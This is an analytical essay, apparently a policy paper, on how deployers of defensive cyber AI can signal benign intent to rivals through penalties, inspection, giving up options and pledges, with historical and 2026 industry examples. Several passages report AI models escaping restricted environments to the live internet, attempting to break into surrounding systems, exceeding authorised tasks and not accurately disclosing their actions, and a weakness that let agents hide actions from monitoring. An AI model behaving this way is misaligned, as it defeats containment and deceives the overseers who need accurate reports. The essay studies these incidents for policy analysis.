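Fear of waiting can also make a penalty near the minimum fail. In the basic game, a penalty of 105 would stop a hostile deployer. But if the deployer would lose r = 15 by holding back and 10 by refusing the penalty, it would accept the penalty and attack, for a net loss of 5. If r is only 5, the penalty must reach 105 to deter an attack, and accepting it still doesn't show whether the deployer is hostile.

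A signal that separates hostile deployers from benign ones is not obviously better than a penalty that binds both. If the signal separates them, the rival takes preventive action against every hostile deployer, so a 30 per cent chance of hostility means a 30 per cent chance of a clash. If a penalty binds both types instead, nobody attacks. A benign deployer gets the same payoff in both cases, and the rival does better without the clash.

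### The hostile type must pay more

Scholars first worked out these ideas for threats, where sunk costs do work. Slantchev's notes describe a crisis in which a challenger is either tough, meaning willing to fight, or weak. Both would gain 10 if the other side gave way. Escalating lowers a tough challenger's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 11. A weak challenger would lose 1 even if its bluff succeeded, so it never escalates. The tough one does, the defender believes it is tough, and war does not occur.

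If the weak challenger instead loses 7 by escalating, a successful bluff still gains it 3 overall, so it sometimes bluffs. But the loss makes bluffing less attractive, so a doubtful defender can deter it by resisting 15 per cent of the time, rather than the half it would need if the challenger lost nothing by escalating. The risk of war falls to about a third of what it was. A signal that hurts hostile deployers more than benign ones could likewise be useful even if hostile deployers sometimes send it too.

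In Fearon's (1997) model in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, leaders never bluff with either sunk costs or tied hands. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Neither finding transfers to a deployer that wants to reassure a rival.

In a crisis over territory, the state that really intends to fight often has more at stake than a bluffer, so it will accept greater losses to be believed. In Patell and Guest's game, the dishonest sender has more at stake, because winning the rival's trust lets it attack. Hostile deployers in the game bluff by accepting any sunk cost that a benign one would accept. Tying hands makes war more likely in a territorial crisis, because a leader who has publicly promised to fight finds it harder to back down, but it makes war less likely here, because a deployer that has accepted a penalty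 for attacking finds it harder to start one.

In general, a signal is revealing only if a hostile deployer loses more by sending it than a benign one does, by enough to cancel the extra benefit the hostile deployer gets from being believed. In this game, that extra benefit is G. A benign deployer must lose no more than 10 by sending the signal, and a hostile one must lose at least 110.

Spending money is about equally costly for hostile and peaceful deployers, but a hostile one loses more by giving up an opportunity to attack. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain the reasoning behind a well-known model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Both types of state lose equally if someone exploits their cooperation, but only a hostile state gains from exploiting others, so only a hostile state gives up that gain when it cooperates. A state can therefore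 signal that it is not hostile by cutting its offensive forces, passing up an easy chance to expand, or buying weapons that are mainly useful for defence.

The deployer of a defender AI should give up capabilities that only an attacker would need. The security agency could remove the system's tools for tampering with power grid controllers, if no rogue AI is likely to run on them. It could also remove the system's ability to leave a backdoor in a network after a hunt. A firm could make its system unable to copy files from a competitor's servers. Any of these changes would remove much of a hostile deployer's reason for having the system, while taking little from a benign one.

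But these changes work mainly by limiting what the deployer can do. Suppose the agency gives up every means of attacking the rival, which slightly weakens its defence against rogue AI and lowers its payoff by 4. Benign or hostile, the agency ends up with −4, and a hostile agency still prefers that to the −10 it would get if the rival took preventive action. A hostile agency therefore makes the same changes as a benign one, and the rival still doesn't know which it is facing. That uncertainty matters less if the rival can check that the agency has nothing left to attack with.

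Some scholars doubt that states can often send signals that a hostile state would not. Yoder and Haynes describe the objection as a "Goldilocks problem". When a state feels insecure, it may refuse to give up weapons even if it is benign, because doing so would leave it too exposed. When taking advantage of others is difficult anyway, a hostile state gives up little by cooperating and can wait for a better chance. Both problems could affect a defender AI. A rival would obviously want its stealth removed, but a benign agency would also have reason to keep it, because a rogue AI that detects the defender may escape. A hostile agency whose system isn't ready yet loses nothing by promising to stay out of foreign networks this year.

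Kydd replies that states can always find an intermediate level of risk that only benign states will accept. This argument depends on building trust in stages.

### Reducing what an attack would gain

To bind a deployer, the penalty must be as large as G, the gain from an attack, so a system that is less useful for attacking needs a smaller penalty. If the agency's changes to its defender AI cut that gain from 100 to 30, a penalty of 30 is enough. Political leaders who refused a penalty of 100 may well accept one of 30.

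If the firm's system can no longer copy files but can still shut down a competitor's servers, the firm's gain (G) may drop sharply while the competitor's possible loss (L) hardly changes. The competitor's threshold for acting then stays about the same, but a much smaller penalty is enough to deter the firm. Limiting how many machines the system can shut down at once would reduce both G and L, which would lower the penalty needed and raise the threshold.

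Reducing G does not make sunk costs a reliable signal, because a hostile deployer will still pay up to G + C and a benign one only up to C. With G at 30 and C at 10, the limits are 40 and 10. They are equal only when G is zero, and then rivals no longer need reassurance.

### Changing the assumptions

Patell and Guest designed their game for the hardest case, in which the deployer is sure to gain overwhelming power. A defender AI would give its deployer less power than that, and the game also simplifies the deployer, the rival and their relationship. The table shows the running example recalculated with one assumption changed at a time.

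| Assumption changed | Most a benign deployer would spend as a sunk cost | Most a hostile deployer would spend | Penalty that stops an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 110 | 100 |
| An attack works six times in ten, and costs the attacker 100 when it fails | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Preventive action works only four times in five | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| There is only a 20 per cent chance that the rival would act without a signal | 2 | 22 | 100 |
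| A benign deployer gains 150 from being trusted | 160 | 110 | 100 |

The game gives the attacker a decisive advantage, since an attack always succeeds and brings no retaliation. This seems to overstate what a defender AI can do, because it might fail to cripple the rival's networks and provoke a counter-attack. If an attack succeeds six times in ten, and the agency gains 100 when it succeeds and loses 100 when it fails, the expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20. The necessary penalty then drops from 100 to 20, so binding becomes much easier.

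Sunk costs still don't distinguish a hostile deployer from a benign one. Patell and Guest attribute this to a decisive advantage making attack nearly risk-free, but the problem seems broader. A hostile deployer that expects any gain from attacking will pay more to be trusted than a benign one that only wants to avoid sabotage, and a hostile one that expects a loss won't attack.

The advantage might also be temporary. Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect to catch up, in which case a commitment only has to last until they do. This makes the deployer's task easier, but it also gives a hostile deployer a reason to attack while it can. That raises r, so the penalty must be larger too.

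In the basic game, a hostile deployer accepts a binding penalty because its rival would certainly respond to a refusal with preventive action, and that action would certainly succeed. If preventive action works only four times in five, a hostile deployer that refuses the penalty loses 10 but has a one-in-five chance of gaining 100. It therefore refuses, since its expected payoff is 10, compared with 0 for accepting. A benign deployer still accepts, because it would lose 10 by refusing and gain nothing.

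The penalty now reveals whether a deployer is hostile, even if a hostile deployer has no fear of waiting. With these numbers, that happens whenever preventive action fails more than one time in ten. Covert sabotage of software probably fails much more often than that, since the deployer can often repair the damage. A rival should therefore take it seriously when a deployer refuses a penalty that would not harm a benign one. It should also allow for innocent reasons to refuse, such as distrust of whoever would judge whether an attack had taken place.

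In the game, the rival doesn't know the deployer's type, but the deployer knows everything about the rival. A real deployer can only guess how frightened the rival is and what the rival would lose by taking preventive action. If the agency thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival would act without a signal, the benign type will spend at most 2 on a signal and the hostile type at most 22, so the sunk cost again fails to separate them. A penalty of 100 would separate them, because a hostile agency will refuse if it expects the rival not to act on a refusal four times in five.

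The rival may also be hostile, so a benign deployer has to worry about what it exposes when it gives up capabilities. This brings back the Goldilocks problem.

Uncertainty about what a rival wants can sometimes make signals more honest. Haynes and Yoder's *Offsetting Uncertainty* models disputes in which the other side's preferences determine which actions count as cooperative. A state that doesn't know which action will look friendly has little reason to fake one, so it pursues its real goals and reveals them. This probably applies only to some of a defender AI's behaviour. Every rival wants the deployer to stay out of its military networks, so a hostile deployer knows which behaviour to fake. It may be less sure whether a rival would welcome an unrequested warning about a rogue AI in the rival's systems or treat the warning as proof of spying.

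Rivals may also be unsure how patient the deployer is. In *A Question of Costliness* (Haynes 2019), a receiver that does not know how much the sender cares about the future finds it harder to judge how costly a signal is. For a deployer, this affects penalties most. Suppose an impatient firm treats a loss that is a year away as 80 per cent of the same loss today. A court award of 100 that arrives five years after the attack then deters it only as much as an immediate loss of about 33. The award would have to be about three times as large to deter the firm as much as an immediate loss of 100, though an earlier payment would also strengthen the deterrent.

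Besides trusting the deployer completely or sabotaging it, a real rival can trust it a little and keep its guard up. Suppose the rival accepts the agency's signal but keeps its most important systems disconnected, so that an attack would bring a hostile agency only 20. The agency would then spend at most 30 on deception, and a penalty of 20 would be enough to deter it. A benign agency loses little, since it had no plans for those systems.

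Work on rising powers supports this kind of caution. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, uses a formal model to show that a declining state can reduce a rising state's incentive to send dishonest signals through limited containment short of war. *The Uncertainty of Decline*, a dissertation, adds that such opposition can lead hostile rising states to reveal themselves by behaving uncooperatively, since they gain less from deception. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, argue that limited conflict can help rivals build trust and avoid a larger fight. None of these models is about software, and a rival's precautions could alarm a benign deployer. But the models suggest that a deployer should not treat a cautious response to its signal as a failure.

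**The value of trust.** Patell and Guest rule out sunk costs as a signal mainly by assuming that both types suffer equally from preventive action and that a benign deployer gains nothing else from being trusted. A hostile deployer therefore always wants trust more than a benign one does. Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy players will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Patell and Guest's game has no gains from cooperation that could make a benign deployer want trust more than a hostile one.

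A real deployer might gain a good deal from cooperation. A trusted agency could receive early warnings of rogue AI from other governments, and a trusted firm could win customers who let its system into their networks. If a benign deployer valued cooperation at 150 and a hostile one did not value it at all, the benign one would spend up to 160 on the signal and the hostile one only 110. A sunk cost between those figures would show that the deployer was benign.

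This requires cooperation to be worth more than an attack, which is hard to believe for a system that could overpower a rival state but easier to believe for a limited defender AI. If an attack would gain 20 and lasting cooperation is worth 40 to a benign deployer, that deployer will spend up to 50 and a hostile one only 30. The agency could then reassure its rival by making an expensive contribution it cannot recover, such as paying for the rival's own defences against rogue AI, as long as the rival believes the agency values the relationship that much. A hostile agency would claim to value it too, so the rival would need evidence beyond the agency's word, such as how much the agency already relies on shared warnings.

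## Spending money and giving up options

A deployer can spend money or give up an option right away, without negotiating a treaty. Spending alone rarely shows that a deployer is benign, since a hostile one will pay just as much. But some spending makes the rival safer whoever pays for it, and some options are worth far more to an attacker than to a defender.

### Hardening other people's systems

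Suppose the security agency in the running example pays to strengthen the networks of its rival and of hospitals and power companies in third countries. A hostile agency would pay too, so the rival learns nothing about the agency's motives from the payment. But if the rival puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent and the work cuts its loss in an attack from 50 to 30, its expected loss from waiting falls from 15 to 9. It would lose 10 by taking preventive action, so it can hold back.

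A hostile agency would try to pay in a way that preserved its ability to attack. If it repaired the rival's networks itself, it could fix most of the flaws it found, keep the rest secret, and learn how the networks fit together. The rival would do better to take the money and hire its own engineers.

AI companies already spend large sums on other people's security, mostly by providing their own products. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, the AI company Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. The donations went to open-source security bodies and the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project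 Glasswing*. OpenAI offers $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and others, according to the page for *Daybreak*, its cybersecurity programme.

Giving away model credits costs a company only what it spends on running the model, and may bring in paying customers later. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. A rival should value a gift at what it costs the giver, minus what the giver expects to earn from it. By that measure, Anthropic's $4 million in cash may be better evidence of goodwill, dollar for dollar, than its $100 million in credits.

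The rival should also subtract whatever the deployer would have spent anyway. Patell and Guest make this point about research into making AI models follow their developers' rules. Governments and companies want obedient models for their own purposes, so spending on that research is weak evidence of restraint.

### Publishing tools and patches

A hostile deployer would publish some software patches too, since it uses much of the same software as everyone else. But once users install a patch, the deployer can no longer use the flaw against them. Each patch therefore slightly reduces a hostile deployer's ability to attack, which spending money does not do.

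Rivals also use much of the same software. In ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions to the model, analysts at the consulting firm IDC point out that Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government services rely heavily on open-source software in which Mythos has found serious flaws. Fixing those flaws protects China along with everyone else.

Fixing flaws in open-source software is a signal that rivals can check for themselves, because the code is public and anyone can read an accepted patch to see what it repairs. OpenAI reports that its work with outside security firms has turned up 1,885 possible flaws in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers have accepted.

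A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so a rival that is slow to update its machines could be in more danger for a few weeks after the deployer publishes one. The deployer can reduce this danger by warning the rival's security staff when it warns its own allies.

Defensive tools are harder to judge, because a program that scans software for flaws works equally well for attackers. It would be safer for the agency to give the rival a tool that recognises the agency's own defender AI. If the rival found unfamiliar software in its networks during a genuine hunt, it could work out whose it was. A benign agency would lose some stealth, since a rogue AI might get hold of the tool. A hostile agency could attack with an unmarked version of its system, so the tool would help prevent mistakes but give little protection against a planned attack.

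### Paying for permanent inspection

Outside inspection is the most useful of the three ways to spend money because a hostile deployer would risk being caught. The fee matters little, since hostile and peaceful deployers could both afford it.

Suppose a hostile agency would gain 100 if it prepared an attack undetected and get 0 if it held back. It would lose 10 if inspectors caught it early enough for the rival to take preventive action. If inspectors would catch it 90 per cent of the time, preparing an attack would yield an average of 1, barely better than holding back. At 95 per cent, the average would be −4.5, and the agency would do better to leave the rival alone. The break-even point is about 91 per cent. Above that, inspection deters even a hostile agency, as a binding penalty would.

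Below the break-even point, inspection still helps the rival. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the rival faces a 3 per cent chance of a successful attack and a 27 per cent chance of having to take preventive action. Its expected loss is 4.2, compared with 15 if it waits without inspectors.

These figures assume that the inspectors are competent, honest and able to look where they like. The rival should therefore have a say in choosing them. The agency could also fund the inspections through an endowment it cannot reclaim, so that it can't end them by stopping the payments when relations worsen.

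Outside review can find weaknesses without confirming that they have been fixed. In a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups had not verified the repairs. A rival would want inspectors to be able to return and check such repairs.

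### Options a deployer could give up

Giving up an option reassures a rival most when the option is useful mainly for attack. The four options below differ a good deal in how well they meet that condition and in how easily a rival could check that the deployer had given them up.

| Option given up | What a benign deployer loses | What a hostile deployer loses | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
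| Reach outside its own networks | The ability to chase a rogue AI abroad | Its means of attacking the rival | Outgoing traffic, if a neutral operator runs the gateway |
| A stockpile of unpatched flaws | Some ways into machines that a rogue AI has taken over | Some ways into the rival's networks, until it finds others | A dated list of flaws, compared with what the rival finds itself |
| Most copies of the system | Speed in a large outbreak | The ability to hit many targets at once | The number of chips at a dedicated site |
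| Early or general release | Sales, and the help its system would give other defenders | Sales only | Whether outsiders can use the system, but not what happens inside |

Confining the defender AI to the deployer's own networks should be the most convincing of these, because it takes away nearly everything a hostile deployer wants, but it is difficult to prove. A neutral operator could run the only gateway between the AI and the outside world and log what passes through it. But even a deployer that sincerely wants to confine an AI system may fail. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. When OpenAI then set teams of agents to test its defences, the agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day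 pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it has closed those routes.

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that makes an attack difficult or impossible. A deployer could build a system that lacks the ability to attack, or one that can attack but refuses to. The second kind would not reassure a careful rival, because the deployer always holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who holds them can easily undo the training that makes it refuse.

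A system that cannot attack is better evidence, but skills such as hacking may appear as a by-product when developers make a model more capable in general. The model might also help its owner build a successor that can attack. And the rival would need to know that the deployer has no second, hidden system. Checking this might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the deployer's whole country, which few governments would agree to.

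Nuclear states fit some warheads with electronic locks, called permissive action links, so that nobody can use them without authorisation. These locks can stop a rogue officer but not the government that holds the codes. A limit on a defender AI has the same weakness if the deployer can remove it without anyone else's agreement.

**Unpatched flaws.** A deployer with a stockpile of flaws that nobody else knows about can break into other people's machines at will. A benign deployer would lose very little by giving up the stockpile, unless it meant to pursue rogue AI abroad. A hostile deployer's loss used to be serious, because such flaws were rare and expensive to find.

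AI has made it faster to replace a stockpile of undisclosed flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that Mythos had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 6,202 flaws that it estimated were serious. A deployer with a model like that could disclose its whole stockpile and build a new one within a week. The rival should therefore care less about a single large disclosure than about whether the deployer keeps reporting what it finds, month after month.

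An honest deployer can also look as though it is hoarding software flaws, because outsiders can't easily tell a backlog of unreported flaws from a private stockpile. In May Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to the software's maintainers. Of the 530 it had reported, the maintainers had fixed 75, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

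To help show that it reports the software flaws it finds instead of keeping them secret, the deployer could publish a dated fingerprint of each flaw when it finds it. This is a short code, computed from a description of the flaw, that reveals nothing until the deployer releases the description. The rival could later confirm that the deployer reported every listed flaw on time. It couldn't see flaws that the deployer never listed, but it could scan the same software with its own AI. If the rival kept finding serious flaws that a better-equipped deployer had apparently missed, it would have reason to worry.

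**Fewer copies.** A defender AI might need hundreds of copies to answer a swarm like the one behind the July intrusion. A deployer that kept only a few would respond more slowly to a large outbreak, but if it were hostile, it couldn't disable many of a rival's systems at once. Copying software takes minutes, so the limit is credible only if the copies depend on hardware that outsiders can count, such as a fixed set of chips at a single site, and the software won't run elsewhere. Researchers have proposed mechanisms built into AI hardware that could enforce such limits, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop.

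Delayed or restricted release is the easiest of the four measures for a rival to notice, but it gives the rival the least evidence about whether the deployer will attack. A deployer that doesn't sell its system can still use it, so the lost sales are another sunk cost. Delaying the system's development would give the rival time to prepare, but the rival would need to see inside the deployer's laboratories to know that the delay was real.

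### Anthropic's delay of Claude

In October 2023 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, which applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI. One of its cases was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The study treated this as a costly signal of restraint. Anthropic gave up future revenue, which the study classed as an instalment cost, to avoid setting off the kind of hurried competition that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

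This reading is reasonable as evidence of how keen Anthropic was to race, since a company set on winning the market would have been more reluctant to delay than a cautious one. But a company might also hold a product back because it isn't ready, or because it lacks the computing power to serve many users. Few outsiders knew Claude existed while Anthropic was holding it back, so the delay could reassure people only in retrospect. It also had no bearing on what Anthropic might do with Claude privately. CSET itself warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and a foreign defence ministry might not see lost subscriptions as a sacrifice.

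The study caused trouble at OpenAI because it compared the company unfavourably with Anthropic, a competitor, and Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, relaying the *New York Times*, reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded Toner in an email and said that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which relays the *New Yorker*, a source said that Altman then set board members against one another to force her out. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner later said he had lied to board members for the same purpose. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

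The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. The quarrel over the paper was only part of the reason, since Toner said the directors who removed him had distrusted him for years. Still, a study of how to recognise good intentions had become a commercial and legal threat to the head of a competing company. Deployers should expect competitors to dispute favourable readings of their signals.

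Some people had also taken the delay as evidence that Anthropic had a lasting policy of staying behind the most advanced companies and not speeding up the race. They later argued about whether Anthropic had ever promised this. By 2026 the company was building some of the most capable models in the world, and in February it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It was still cautious about releases, though. In April it declined to offer Mythos to the public. By June it had released Claude Fable 5, which is based on Mythos and, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, almost certainly has stricter safety filters than any other leading model.

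The 2023 delay was therefore fair evidence of Anthropic's view of that release at the time, but it was not enough to predict the company's position three years later.

### Restraint or hoarding

People interpreted Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos in very different ways. Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. It gave access to companies that maintain widely used software, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to help defenders repair their systems first.

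Some Chinese commentators accepted this. ChinaTalk translates an article from the technology outlet GeekPark that defends the decision as a gamble on "responsible AI", and an anonymous security researcher told another outlet that letting big companies test their own systems first made sense. Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, published a more cynical account, imagining that Anthropic would announce that dangerous hackers would soon have similar tools and then charge companies for protection. The IDC analysts were mainly worried about China. They wrote that companies inside Project Glasswing would find and repair flaws quickly, while Chinese companies running the same software would have to manage alone.

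The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese officials see Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resent being denied even ordinary use of it. It also says that the US government cut off foreign access entirely in June. A government's restriction is poor evidence of a company's intentions, and a rival state could reasonably take it as a sign that Washington wanted to keep the advantage for itself.

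American think tanks also had doubts. The Council on Foreign Relations called Project Glasswing an "elite and limited commercial consortium" and noted that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was absent. The Stimson Center published *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

Rosenstock (2023) warns in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that one public signal can mean different things to different receivers. Here the difference comes largely from who gets access. An American bank in the programme sees a dangerous tool kept away from criminals and gets its own security flaws repaired, while a Chinese bank outside it sees a foreign company with a way into its systems and no obligation to warn it.

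Restricted release can even make preventive action more attractive to a rival that is left out. If everyone else's software improves and the rival's does not, an attack on the rival may do more damage. If its possible loss rose from 50 to 60, its threshold for acting would fall from 20 to about 17 per cent.

Fixes to open-source software eventually reach everyone, so the IDC analysts somewhat overstate China's exclusion. But partners get the fixes sooner. By 22 May, only 65 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source projects had a public advisory. A deployer that wants to keep its model private and still look restrained could give rivals the fixes at the same time as its partners, or pay a neutral body to scan the software they all use.

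### OpenAI's pauses and restrictions

OpenAI delayed or restricted its own work several times in 2026, at some cost. After the Hugging Face intrusion, it paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. On 1 September it announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and it limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers. After the September escape, it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

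Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the September escape involved a different model, so the second pause and the shelving were separate decisions.

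These pauses were real sacrifices by a company that competes hard for customers. They mainly address the fear that a deployer will lose control of its AI. A deployer planning an attack would also want a controllable system, so the pauses should hardly change a rival government's view of the danger of an attack.

The restriction on Astra could even increase the fear of a deliberate attack. Forlini reports that the small group with full access includes the US government. OpenAI presumably sees the government as a responsible customer protecting critical infrastructure, but a rival state fears this customer most. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had also given approved defenders a less restricted version of an existing model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). An outsider could describe the policy as tightening limits for the public while loosening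 them for trusted Americans.

OpenAI's claims about Astra's behaviour also need outside support. In OpenAI's own tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than the earlier model to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both results can be true because the tests were different, but a rival that had heard only OpenAI's results would have been too confident in Astra.

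Restrictions also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits will block some legitimate work on fixing security weaknesses. When the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June, security specialists quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) feared that companies would remove abilities that defenders rely on. This loss is large for a benign deployer of a defender AI, because the system exists to help defenders.

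### Two decisions by states

States have given up whole classes of weapons without waiting for a rival to agree. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Over the next few years it did so and turned over part of its main biological weapons laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research.

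The decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own secret programme, hiding much of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a scientist who helped run the programme before moving to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

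Their disbelief was wrong but understandable. American officials thought biological weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, so a hostile United States would have lost little by renouncing them. It could also have kept a secret programme, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. For the same reason, the United States could not easily see that the Soviet Union was cheating. Renouncing the weapons was probably still worthwhile, since the United States didn't need them and gained a treaty that made biological weapons illegitimate.

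In 1991 a similar gesture got a much better response. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make his steps depend on its answer. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, made further promises in January 1992.

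The United States could again spare the weapons involved, because the Soviet threat to western Europe was collapsing. But the rival's situation had changed. Gorbachev had survived an attempted coup in August, and both governments feared that warheads scattered across a disintegrating country would fall into the wrong hands. He therefore already had cause to cut his arsenal when Bush gave him another reason. Outsiders could see some of the American steps, such as bombers standing down from alert, but not the destruction of warheads. Neither side had the right to inspect the other's destruction work, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

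A defender AI is harder to check from outside than a bomber force. Like a biological weapons programme, it fits in ordinary buildings, has peaceful uses and leaves little for a satellite to photograph. An agency that only announced it had deleted its system's offensive tools should expect the disbelief Nixon met from the Soviets when he renounced biological weapons. It would have a better chance with a step its rival already wanted to take, as Gorbachev wanted to cut nuclear weapons in 1991. For instance, both states would presumably like to keep AI of every kind away from the computers that control nuclear weapons, so the agency could promise to stay out of the rival's and invite the rival to do the same. It would lose very little if the rival refused.

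## Binding oneself through pledges, law and forfeits

A promise to stay out of a rival's nuclear computers binds the agency only if the agency would lose at least as much by breaking it as the 100 it would gain from an attack. A deployer can expose itself to such a loss in several ways. It can make a public pledge in an afternoon, whereas nobody yet knows how to build a weapon that works only in defence. In each case the rival needs to know what the deployer would lose by a breach and who could cancel the arrangement.

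### Public pledges

Political scientists call the harm a leader suffers for breaking a public promise an audience cost. Voters can impose it by turning against the leader, and other governments can impose it by no longer believing the country. Patell and Guest describe a version in which the United States would publicly promise to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. The deployer of a defender AI could declare that the system will never enter the rival's networks without consent. However, the leader who makes such a pledge, or a successor, can withdraw it with a speech.

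Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested whether a record of restraint makes a promise easier to believe. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands (which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu) and said it looked forward to peaceful relations. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, while others read that it had later pressed Vietnam for more. The researchers also varied which side had the stronger forces in the region.

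Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to keep challenging American forces even after it got the islands. A record of restraint made China's assurance more credible by about a third of a point, and military superiority made it less credible by about a fifth. The record did not weaken China's threats, and it made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. The finding about power is a problem for deployers, because a more capable defender AI should make the same promise harder to believe.

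The record explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The China that pressed Vietnam had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have reacted to its aggression rather than to the broken deal.

Patell and Guest cite an experiment by Takei (2025) as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible. The experiment separated the effect of breaking a commitment from the effect of the military build-up itself. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about the same huge future build-up by either China or Japan, but only some learned that it departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. That information cut the share who would believe China's future promises by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was 5 points, which could have been due to chance. Respondents also said whether they supported the change of policy, would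 work with the government, trusted the government and trusted its citizens. Across the two countries, only three of these eight comparisons showed a clear loss, and China did no worse than Japan.

If foreign officials react the same way, an intrusion into the rival's networks would mostly reduce trust in the agency among governments that already had little. Its allies, whose help it needs every week, would be more forgiving.

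The penalty for breaking a pledge can also come late and fall on someone other than the person who broke it. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 after Muammar Gaddafi sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In 2011 the United States joined the air campaign that helped to overthrow him, which Cebul and colleagues describe as arguably a breach. North Korea's foreign ministry soon pointed to Libya as proof that disarming invites attack. The president who ordered the strikes won re-election the following year, and later American negotiators had to deal with North Korea's argument.

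### Whether voters punish a breach that helps them

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Experiments on similar promises mostly support this view.

In 2014 Levy, McKoy and colleagues asked 2,226 Americans about a president's response to one country's invasion of another, and reported the results in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). When the president threatened to intervene and then did so, 53 per cent approved. When the president promised to stay out and then sent troops, approval was 12 points lower, at 41 per cent. But some respondents who read about the broken promise also read that the president had received new information showing that intervention was in the national interest, and that military experts agreed. Of these, 51 per cent approved, nearly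 as many as when the president had carried out a threat to intervene.

This is a serious problem for a defender AI. An agency that used a hunt for rogue AI as cover to attack a rival would justify the attack with that kind of new information, announcing that a rogue AI had spread into the rival's networks. Most of the evidence would be secret, so voters could not check the claim.

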